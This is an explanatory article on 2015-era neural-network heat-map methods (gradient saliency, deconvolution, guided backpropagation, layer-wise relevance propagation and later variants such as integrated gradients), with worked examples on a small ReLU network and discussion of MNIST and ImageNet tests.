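# Relevance propagation and the neural network explanation methods of 2015, and what tests on MNIST can show about them

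## Explaining a single prediction with a heat map

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "3" or "tennis ball". The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. A person can learn very little from those weights about why a given picture got its label. A heat map is one attempt to explain a single prediction, by giving each pixel of the input image a number for how much it mattered to that prediction. The heat map has the same shape as the image, so people usually colour it in and look at the two side by side.

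By 2015 researchers had three families of methods for making heat maps from neural networks: gradient saliency, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All three work backwards through the network from its output to the pixels. They can produce quite different maps for the same network and image, partly because each family defines "how much that pixel mattered" differently.

### How a network computes a class score

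A greyscale image is a list of numbers x, one per pixel, and the network is a function f that turns the list into a score. It does this in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs (activations) of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ:

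a_j = σ( Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j )

The product a_i · w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. The usual activation function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. For a given image, the neurons that the ReLU sets to zero contribute nothing to the next layer, and the set of these neurons changes from image to image.

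Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting feature map shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in their first layer. Max-pooling often follows a convolutional layer. It shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, such as 3 by 3.

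The final layer has one neuron for each class, and that neuron's output is the class score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Heat maps generally start from the score before the softmax. The reason, given by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that the probability of a class can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. With two classes scoring 5 and 3, the softmax gives the higher one a probability of 0.88. If the lower score drops to 1, the probability becomes 0.98, although the evidence for the winning class has not changed.

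The weights come from training on labelled images. Training requires the derivative of the network's error with respect to every weight, and backpropagation computes all of these in one backward pass, applying the chain rule one layer at a time. A backward pass can also start from a class score and continue to the input, which gives the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel. Deconvolution and LRP also work backward through the layers, but they propagate quantities other than derivatives.

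### One prediction, a whole class and the outline of an object

A heat map here explains one score for one image. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) contrasted such single-case explanations with the older practice of feature selection, which ranks inputs by their usefulness over an entire data set. Its toy example has two input coordinates and a class that occupies a triangle. The two coordinates are equally important over the whole data set, but near either of the triangle's two shorter sides, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

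The same thing happened with real data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and in general an epoxide group pushed the prediction towards "yes". In steroids containing that group, the effect almost disappeared, which agrees with what chemists knew. A single ranking of features for the full data set would not have shown this exception.

Another question is what a class looks like in general. To answer it, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise one class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. This produces a synthetic picture which, for a dog class, may contain several dog-like fragments. The picture describes the trained network, not any particular photograph. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, likewise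 treat interpreting a concept that a network has learned and explaining its predictions as separate problems.

Segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object, is easy to mistake for explanation because a good segmentation looks sensible. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) illustrated the difference with a handwritten 3 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. A map that highlights all of the ink marks the whole digit, but those pixels alone are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The missing stroke on the left side also helps distinguish the 3, so blank pixels can be evidence too.

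The background of an image can matter too. Zeiler and Fergus examined a feature map that responded to the grass behind the objects in a set of photographs and ignored the objects themselves. If a network relies on grass to recognise an animal, a correct heat map has to mark the grass, even if a person expected to see the animal marked. This kind of correctness is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which a heat map reflects what the network used, as opposed to what a person finds plausible. Samek and colleagues praised their relevance map of the 3 for matching human intuition, which makes it plausible, but the network might have used something else.

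### Three questions about the same score

A very small linear model is enough to distinguish the different meanings of "mattered". The 2017 paper *Learning how to explain neural networks* analyses models of roughly this kind.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) describes a measurement that mixes a signal with a distractor, which is interference that carries no information about the answer. Suppose input x1 records the signal plus the distractor, x2 records only the distractor, and the score is x1 − x2, which cancels the distractor. If the signal is 2 and the distractor is 3, then x1 = 5, x2 = 3, and the score is 2.

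Gradient saliency measures how changing each input would alter the score. Raising x1 by one unit raises the score by one, and raising x2 by one unit lowers it by one, so the two inputs are equally influential by this measure. Simonyan and colleagues describe their maps as showing which pixels need to change the least to affect the class score the most.

The signal is present only in x1, so the pattern that drove the activity is 2 in x1 and 0 in x2. The weights of 1 and −1 do not reveal this pattern, because x2 has a large weight only to cancel the distractor. Zeiler and Fergus built deconvolution to show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation" inside a network, though their procedure may or may not recover that pattern.

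Here the pixels x1 and x2 contributed 5 and −3, which add up to the score of 2. LRP generalises this decomposition to deep networks. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) look for a share for every pixel, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against, such that the shares sum to f(x). They measure the score from f(x) = 0, which they take as the point of greatest uncertainty about the class. Different shares can have the same sum (1 and 1 also make 2), so a method of this type needs further rules to determine them.

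People disagree about which of these to call an "explanation". Samek and colleagues argue that derivatives, strictly speaking, do not explain a decision, because they show what would make a picture more or less car-like but not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Baehrens and colleagues had called such derivatives explanations, and one of their applications was drug discovery, where chemists want to know how to modify a compound to improve it. Derivatives seem right for that purpose. A person checking whether a classifier relied on the grass would probably want the division of the score.

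### From kernel classifiers to relevance propagation

Baehrens and colleagues released their paper in December 2009, and a journal published it in 2010. They defined an explanation as the gradient of the predicted class probability. They worked mainly with kernel classifiers, which judge a new example by its similarity to training examples. One demonstration separated handwritten 2s from 8s in 16-by-16-pixel images from the US Postal Service. The gradients showed which strokes to add to a 2 to push the prediction towards 8.

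Interest in neural networks rose sharply after 2012, when a convolutional network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus wrote that nobody had much idea why such networks performed so well, and that without this understanding, improving them meant trial and error. They presented their deconvolution method in response. A month later Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to a similar network and pointed out that deconvolution is nearly the same computation, except in how it handles the ReLU.

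Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the two treatments, in *Striving for Simplicity* (December 2014). They needed it because deconvolution gave poor pictures of the higher layers in their networks, which had no max-pooling.

Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015, about fourteen months after the journal received the manuscript. They tried it on photographs, synthetic shapes and handwritten digits, using both neural networks and an older type of classifier. In September 2015 Samek and colleagues compared gradient saliency, deconvolution and LRP on three large collections of photographs. They used a numerical test instead of judging by eye, and LRP did best. All five had also co-written the LRP paper, which is a reason to look closely at how the test works.

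### MNIST and ILSVRC

MNIST, one of two data sets that recur in this literature, contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of single handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges made it in the 1990s from material held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a process that Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed in *Cold Case*. The original training digits came from Census Bureau employees, and the original test digits, which were considerably harder, came from high school students. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two groups so that MNIST's training and test images would resemble each other.

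They also scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in the frame by its centre of gravity. So at least 384 of the 784 pixels in every image are blank, and the digit is always in about the same place. The task is easy by current standards. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), humans recognise essentially all the digits, and Yadav and Bottou retrained a small convolutional network of 1990s design, which got 0.82% of the test images wrong.

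The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its classification data, which consist of colour photographs from Flickr and web search engines in 1,000 classes. The 2012 to 2014 editions had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Paid online workers checked the labels by voting, and were told to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered or the object partly hidden. Each photograph has one label even when it contains several kinds of thing, and the labelled object fills about 36% of the picture on average. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so some of the distinctions are fine.

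A typical network of the period took in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. An MNIST digit has one sixty-fourth as many pixels. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used got its top prediction wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Some ILSVRC images also come with boxes drawn around the labelled objects, for a separate task of locating them, but a network may have based its classification on something outside the boxes.

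### A small network for comparing the methods

The network below is small enough that we can compare the methods by hand. It has two pixels, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, three hidden ReLU units, a single class score f, and no biases.

| Hidden unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Weight in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| h2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h3 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

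Written out, the computation is:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)      = ReLU(2 + 1)   = 3
h2 = ReLU(-x1 + 3·x2)   = ReLU(-2 + 3)  = 1
h3 = ReLU(-2·x1 + x2)   = ReLU(-4 + 1)  = 0
f  = 2·h1 - h2 + h3     = 6 - 1 + 0     = 5
```

Each hidden unit illustrates a different case. The unit h1 is active and supports the class, while h2 is active and counts against it. The ReLU switches h3 off for this input, although h3 would add to the score if it were active. Both h2 and h3 receive one positive and one negative contribution, a case in which the methods tend to give different results. The network has no convolution or pooling, so any difference between two heat maps must come from how the methods handle weights, activations and ReLUs. It also has no biases, because a bias would add a part of the score that belongs to neither pixel.

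## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency computes the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel of an image. The heat map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel.

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the method with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. The score of a deep network is not linear in the pixels, but close to any given image I0 a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that function are the partial derivatives at I0:

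```
S(I) ≈ w·I + b,   where w = ∂S/∂I at I = I0
```

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three:

```
M(i,j) = max over c of |w(i,j,c)|
```

Computing the map takes a single backward pass, and the network needs only ordinary image labels for training. Each published map is an average over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, which probably removed some noise.

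Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) argue in *SmoothGrad* that whether to do this depends on the data. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score. In photographs, a ball may be darker or brighter than its background, and the derivatives have opposite signs in the two cases. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest and can leave the map almost entirely black. The appearance of a published map therefore depends partly on display choices.

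### Locating objects without location labels

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps showed where objects are. They entered the ILSVRC-2013 localisation challenge, which required a box around the object. Their network had learned only from image labels.

The most salient pixels may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, so the method segmented the object before drawing a box around it. It took the top 5% of pixels by saliency as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then used colour models built from these samples to divide the image into object and background. The box went around the largest connected piece of the object. The method repeated these steps for each of the network's five best guesses at the class.

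This gave an error of 46.4% on the test set. The winning entry, which was trained on location labels, had an error of 29.9%. The saliency group's entry from the year before was also trained on location labels, with an older kind of model, and had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

So gradients contain a good deal of information about location, but it is harder to say how much of the 46.4% error is due to the maps. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right, and for 17.7% of the validation images the right class was not among the network's five best guesses. The colour segmentation also helped determine the boxes, and the network may have relied on something outside the box.

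### The gradient of the small network

In the small network from the previous section, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, we can compute the gradient by hand. A backward pass multiplies the signal by the weights on each connection. At a ReLU, it passes the signal on unchanged if the unit was active and stops it if the unit was not. The units h1 and h2 are active here and h3 is not, so the derivatives are:

```
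∂f/∂x1 = 2·1 + (-1)·(-1) =  3
∂f/∂x2 = 2·1 + (-1)·3    = -1
```

The gradient is (3, −1) and the saliency map is (3, 1). Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the score by exactly 0.3, from 5 to 5.3, because a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. With x2 fixed at 1, no unit switches while x1 is between 0.5 and 3. Below 0.5, the unit h3 switches on and the gradient changes to (1, 0).

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Here it gives (3·2, −1·1) = (6, −1), which sums to the class score of 5. The sum equals the score exactly because the network has no biases, so scaling all the pixels by a positive factor scales the score by the same factor. In a network with biases, the sum generally differs from the score by the amount the biases contribute.

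*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate can be quite wrong for single pixels. The value of −1 for x2 implies that removing x2 would raise the score to 6. If we set x2 to 0, however, the unit h2 switches off along the way and the score falls to 4. The two measures therefore disagree about whether x2 is evidence for or against the class.

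The multiplication also tends to make heat maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if black is 0, the map can never mark a black ball on a white background, even when the network classifies it correctly. The same applies to the blank pixels in an MNIST image, including the gap that helps to tell a 3 from an 8.

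### The objection that a derivative does not explain the score

Bach and colleagues rejected derivatives because they wanted to account for the whole class score, measured from zero, whereas a derivative describes only how the score would change if the input changed. Samek and colleagues repeated the criticism in their 2015 comparison.

The difference between the two is easiest to see in a linear classifier, the example Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) use in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The classifier's score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Sensitivity analysis returns the size of each weight (or its square), regardless of the pixel's value. A pixel with weight 4 has sensitivity 4 whether its value is 0 or 10, but it contributes 0 to the score in the first case and 40 in the second. They argue that a feature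 should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present in the image. Sensitivity analysis does not meet this standard on their photograph of a scooter, where the saliency map has large values on the empty street.

Bach and colleagues add that the derivative at x has no direct relationship to the value f(x). If we double both pixels of the small network to (4, 2), the score doubles to 10 but the gradient stays at (3, −1). Adding a constant to the output would also change the score but not the derivatives. A saliency map therefore does not divide the score among the pixels.

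The explanation is relative to a score of zero, so the natural comparison is with a nearby image on the decision boundary, where the score is zero. The gradient at x need not point towards the closest such image, and following it downhill may lead to a distant part of the boundary or to a local minimum where the score is still positive. The small network shows a mild case of this. The closest point to (2, 1) with a score of zero is (0, 1), which is reached by lowering x1 alone. Moving against the gradient also raises x2, which the shortest route does not require, and meets the boundary at about (0, 1.67).

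All of these points are correct, given the aim. The missing relationship to f(x) is perhaps less of a problem than it sounds, because the gradient and the pixel values together recover the score in a ReLU network without biases. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks of this general kind. Much of the objection applies more to the saliency map, which drops the pixel values and the signs, than to the gradient itself.

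### Sensitivity as a question in its own right

One can also reject the aim. Some people, such as the drug chemists mentioned earlier, reasonably want to know which small changes would alter this score, and the gradient shows this exactly.

Baehrens and colleagues give another example, using measurements of 150 iris flowers. They trained a classifier to separate the species *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, and computed a gradient for each test flower. Petal length and width mattered most for both of the other species, and the signs of the gradients showed that setosa has smaller petals than versicolor, while virginica has larger ones. Most people would probably find this explanation useful, but it depends on the signs, which a saliency map leaves out.

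Gradients also have an advantage that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, even if their layers are arranged differently. A heat map that changed with the arrangement would partly reflect that arrangement and not only the function the network computes.

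On this view, the high values on the empty street are not a mistake. Samek, Montavon and colleagues themselves say that putting motorbike-like structures there would raise the scooter score. But adding a motorbike changes the image a lot, and a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. The gradient is exact only as far as the network stays linear around the image, which may not be far.

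### Flat regions and noisy gradients

Gradients have two problems even as measures of sensitivity. The first is saturation. A feature can raise the score to a plateau, where small changes in the feature have no effect and its derivative is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so the derivative at x = 2 is zero even though the output depends entirely on x.

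Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their explanation becomes a zero vector where the class probability is constant. Shrikumar and colleagues show that an inactive ReLU can also make the gradient zero. In their example, the output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and falls to 0.1 when both are −1, because the inputs turn off a hidden unit. With both inputs at −1, the gradient is zero for each, so it does not show that they caused the fall.

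Saliency maps of photographs are also often noisy, with bright pixels scattered far from anything a person would consider important. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found a possible reason while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They took ReLU networks with a single number as input, random weights and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and recorded the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

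They explain this by counting paths. Each path from input to output through active neurons contributes the product of its weights, and the gradient is the sum of these products. Suppose half of the neurons in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. The two inputs then share half of their active neurons in each layer, and so 1/2^L of their active paths through L layers. With random weights, paths that are not shared are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

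The effect is much weaker in residual networks, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. With suitable normalisation and rescaling, the correlation falls only as roughly 1/√L, and Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for one 100-layer design. They saw the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

This result is often relevant to heat maps, but the analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to decrease as training proceeds. Smilkov and colleagues provide some evidence from a trained classifier. They moved gradually from one photograph to another that a person could not tell apart from it, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives changed substantially. Because the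 test covers one pixel in one photograph, it shows that such fluctuations occur but not how common they are. Smilkov and colleagues also concede that the speckles might be faithful, if scattered pixels are central to the network's decision.

### Averaging over many gradients

SmoothGrad is a response to the noise. If the gradient fluctuates between images that look identical, an average over such images should be more informative than the value at any one of them. Smilkov and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the image, compute the saliency map, repeat this n times and take the mean:

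```
SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise),   noise ~ N(0, σ²)
```

*SmoothGrad* reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that going beyond 50 samples changed little. It also found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients in 200 randomly chosen images. This was judged by eye, on the grounds that no ground truth was available, so the finding is about how plausible the maps look. The averaging can also introduce noise. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some of the samples fall outside the range of valid pixel values, and these samples account for as much as 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map. Local averaging also doesn't help much with saturation. For the one-ReLU network at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves the input onto the sloping part of the curve.

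Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by averaging over a longer route. The user picks a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount that the pixel changed:

```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x' + t·(x − x') ) dt
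```

For the one-ReLU network with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole output. In general the values sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of the values a meaning. In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral to within 5%, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and using more computations if it differs too much from f(x) − f(x′).

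The result depends on the baseline. In the small network, a baseline of (0, 0) gives (6, −1), the same as gradient times input, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. The point (0, 1) also scores zero, and using it as the baseline gives (5, 0). Both results add up to the score of 5, but x2 is evidence against the class in the first and irrelevant in the second. A pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero, so a black baseline has the same problem with black balls and blank pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A random-noise image would also qualify, but they prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

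Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with axioms, which leave the choice of baseline to the user. Any path from the baseline to the image that never reverses a pixel's direction of change divides the score completely, but only the straight line always treats two interchangeable pixels alike. This doesn't rule out methods that average over several paths. For the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the entire output to x1, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched on one at a time, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that each of the several sets of axioms that now single out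 integrated gradients fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

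## Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution starts from the activity of one neuron and works back to the pixels to show what in the image made that neuron respond. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus proposed deconvolutional networks in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used one only to inspect a network they had already trained.

### The backward pass, step by step

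The method first runs an image forward through the network. It then picks one activation to examine, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and undoes the layers below one at a time. A typical layer consists of a convolution, a ReLU and max-pooling, so the backward pass undoes the max-pooling first, then the ReLU, then the convolution.

Deconvolution begins with unpooling, an approximate inverse of max-pooling. An exact inverse is impossible because max-pooling discards most of its input. During the forward pass, the method records the position of each maximum in variables called switches. If a 2-by-2 neighbourhood holds the values 1, 4, 0 and 2, the switch stores the position of the 4. On the backward pass, the whole signal goes to that position and the other three get zero.

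The next step applies a ReLU to the backward signal, which sets its negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reason that forward-pass activations are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

Finally, the signal passes through transposed versions of the network's filters. Each position in the feature map adds a copy of its filter to the layer below, scaled by the signal there. This is a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

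The three steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. The result usually resembles a small piece of the original photograph, because the switches come from that photograph.

### Inspecting and improving an ImageNet network

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know what the intermediate layers of an ImageNet network respond to. For each feature map in a random selection, they found the nine strongest activations in the validation images and projected each one back separately. Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards.

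Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve the network design that had won the 2012 competition. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely. They traced these artefacts to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that its filters moved four pixels at a time. They reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7.

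The artefacts disappeared and the network became more accurate. The right class was missing from the five best guesses for 18.1% of the validation images in their replication of the original design, and for 16.5% in the new network. The new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the changes to the first layer may not account for the whole gain. Still, few heat map methods have had this kind of practical success. The projections only had to be good enough to reveal a fault that the error rate could then confirm, so they didn't need to be accurate in detail.

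These projections don't explain a classification, because they start from feature maps in convolutional layers, and one feature map may matter a lot or very little to the final class score. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image help to tell classes apart, because the network learned its features for that purpose. But to see which parts of a photograph the classification depended on, they used occlusion, covering the photograph piece by piece with a grey square. Researchers later used deconvolution to explain class decisions. Springenberg and colleagues projected back from the final layers in 2014, and Samek and colleagues compared deconvolution with other heat maps for the predicted class in 2015.

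### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues noted that deconvolution differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. Both methods send the signal to the position of the maximum at a pooling layer and use the flipped filter at a convolutional layer. At a ReLU, backpropagation stops the signal where the unit was inactive in the forward pass, while deconvolution stops it where the backward signal is negative.

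Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions because deconvolution worked poorly for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. They suggest that no single picture represents a neuron in a high layer, because it responds to many different patterns, so the backward pass needs information about the particular image. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the record of which ReLUs were active. It also drops negative signals, because these come from neurons that lower the activity being examined.

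In the table, z is the weighted sum that entered a unit in the forward pass, and R is the backward signal reaching the unit from the layer above. The last two columns show the results of applying each rule to the small network with pixels (2, 1).

| Method | Signal that the ReLU passes down | Signal at (h1, h2, h3) | Map for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, −1, 0) | (3, −1) |
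| Deconvolution | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2) |

Each backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the class score, so the weights of f bring the same signal, (2, −1, 1), to the hidden units. (Starting from the activation of 5, as Zeiler and Fergus would, multiplies the deconvolution map by 5 and changes nothing else.) The filtering step is also the same for all three. For deconvolution it gives:

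```
x1:  2·1 + 0·(-1) + 1·(-2) = 0
x2:  2·1 + 0·3    + 1·1    = 3
```

Deconvolution sends a signal through h3, although h3 was inactive and added nothing to the score. The weight of −2 between x1 and h3 then cancels the support that x1 receives through h1, so x1 ends up with zero. Yet setting x1 to 0 lowers the score from 5 to 0. Zeiler and Fergus wanted the method to show the input pattern that caused an activation, but it fails to do so here because it includes a signal from an inactive unit, which cannot be part of that cause.

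Guided backpropagation blocks h3 because it was inactive and h2 because its signal is negative. Only h1 is left, and it weights both pixels equally, so they get equal values. The map doesn't show the effect of h2, through which x2 lowers the score. The values add up to 3 for deconvolution and 4 for guided backpropagation, and these totals have no particular relationship to the score of 5.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) puts these methods in a single class, whose members differ mainly in how they treat ReLU and convolutional layers.

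### The same map for every rotation of a digit

The deconvolution map of the small network is (0, 3) for every input. The ReLU rule depends only on the backward signal, the filters are fixed, and the network has no switches, so the image does not affect the calculation. The guided backpropagation map, however, depends on the image. With pixels (0, 1), for instance, h3 becomes active and the map changes from (2, 2) to (0, 3).

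Samek and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network without pooling layers, trained on MNIST. They gave it slightly rotated versions of a handwritten 3. The LRP maps turned with the digit, but the deconvolution map stayed the same, so it no longer lined up with the strokes it was supposed to explain.

They then explained a wrong class by starting the backward pass from the score for "9". A 3 differs from a 9 in the upper left, where the 9 has a stroke that closes its loop. LRP marked the gap there in the 3 as evidence against a 9. Deconvolution could not, because its ReLU step removes negative signals during the backward pass. A negative weight in the first layer can still give a pixel a negative value, but that value reflects the pattern a filter prefers, not evidence against the class.

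The rotated digits are a somewhat unfair test of deconvolution as Zeiler and Fergus used it, because their network had max-pooling. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that with pooling layers, the switches would adapt the maps to the image. Losing negative evidence is a more serious problem, because it happens with or without pooling and also affects guided backpropagation. Samek and colleagues also object that deconvolution does not normalise its signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the final map.

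### Why an untrained network returns a picture of the input

On photographs, deconvolution and especially guided backpropagation give much cleaner pictures than gradient saliency. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the pictures are cleaner because both methods partly reconstruct the input image, and that this reconstruction has little to do with the network's decision.

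Their analysis starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a layer that computes the class scores. All its weights are random numbers with a mean of zero. They prove that if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class score the backward pass starts from.

A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 1) shows why. Suppose the filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only (1, 0) and (0, 1) respond positively to the patch, and their average is (0.5, 0.5), a fainter copy of the patch. With many random filters, the filters that respond to a patch y all point roughly towards it, and their components in other directions cancel. For random weights w with standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is:

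```
E[ w · 1(w·y > 0) ] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖
```

Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with only positive weights, so it reproduces each patch and, by combining the patches, the image. The formula divides each patch by its length ‖y‖, and the proof assumes that all patches have the same length. Patches of a photograph rarely do, so the result should be a version of the image with the differences in strength between patches evened out.

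The gradient and deconvolution both return noise from the same network. The gradient also selects the active filters, but combines them with positive and negative weights, so the copies of the patch tend to cancel. Deconvolution uses only positive weights but includes the inactive filters, and the average over all the filters is zero, as with the four in the example.

Max-pooling makes deconvolution send most of the signal through active units, roughly as guided backpropagation does. The switches mark the largest value in each neighbourhood, which usually belongs to an active unit. The match is imperfect, because a switch can point to an inactive unit or pass over an active one. Nie and colleagues think this mismatch might explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps. Their analysis also fits Springenberg and colleagues' finding that deconvolution needed the switches but guided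 backpropagation did not.

The reconstruction depends on small filters too. The number of filters needed grows with the number of inputs to each filter, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for good accuracy with filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected layer needs far more units because each one takes in the whole image. In their test on a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a cat, a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reconstruction than a random convolutional network with only 64 filters.

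### What changes when the network is trained

The proof covers networks with random weights, but people need explanations of trained networks' decisions. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give a looser argument. Trained filters respond only to certain kinds of patch, such as those that contain an edge, so some patches drop out at each convolutional layer and the reconstruction becomes partial. They then argue that this filtering is nearly the same for every class, because different neurons in the first fully connected layer have weights with very similar distributions. This step is weaker than the theorem, because two neurons' weights can have the same distribution but apply to different inputs, and the published evidence consists of histograms for two neurons. The case for trained networks therefore depends mostly on experiments.

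Most of these used VGG-16, a 16-layer network that Simonyan and Zisserman designed for ImageNet. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random, made a map for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much smaller for deconvolution and guided backpropagation than for gradient saliency. Because the two maps are supposed to explain different class scores, this is strong evidence that maps from the first two methods are largely independent of the class being explained.

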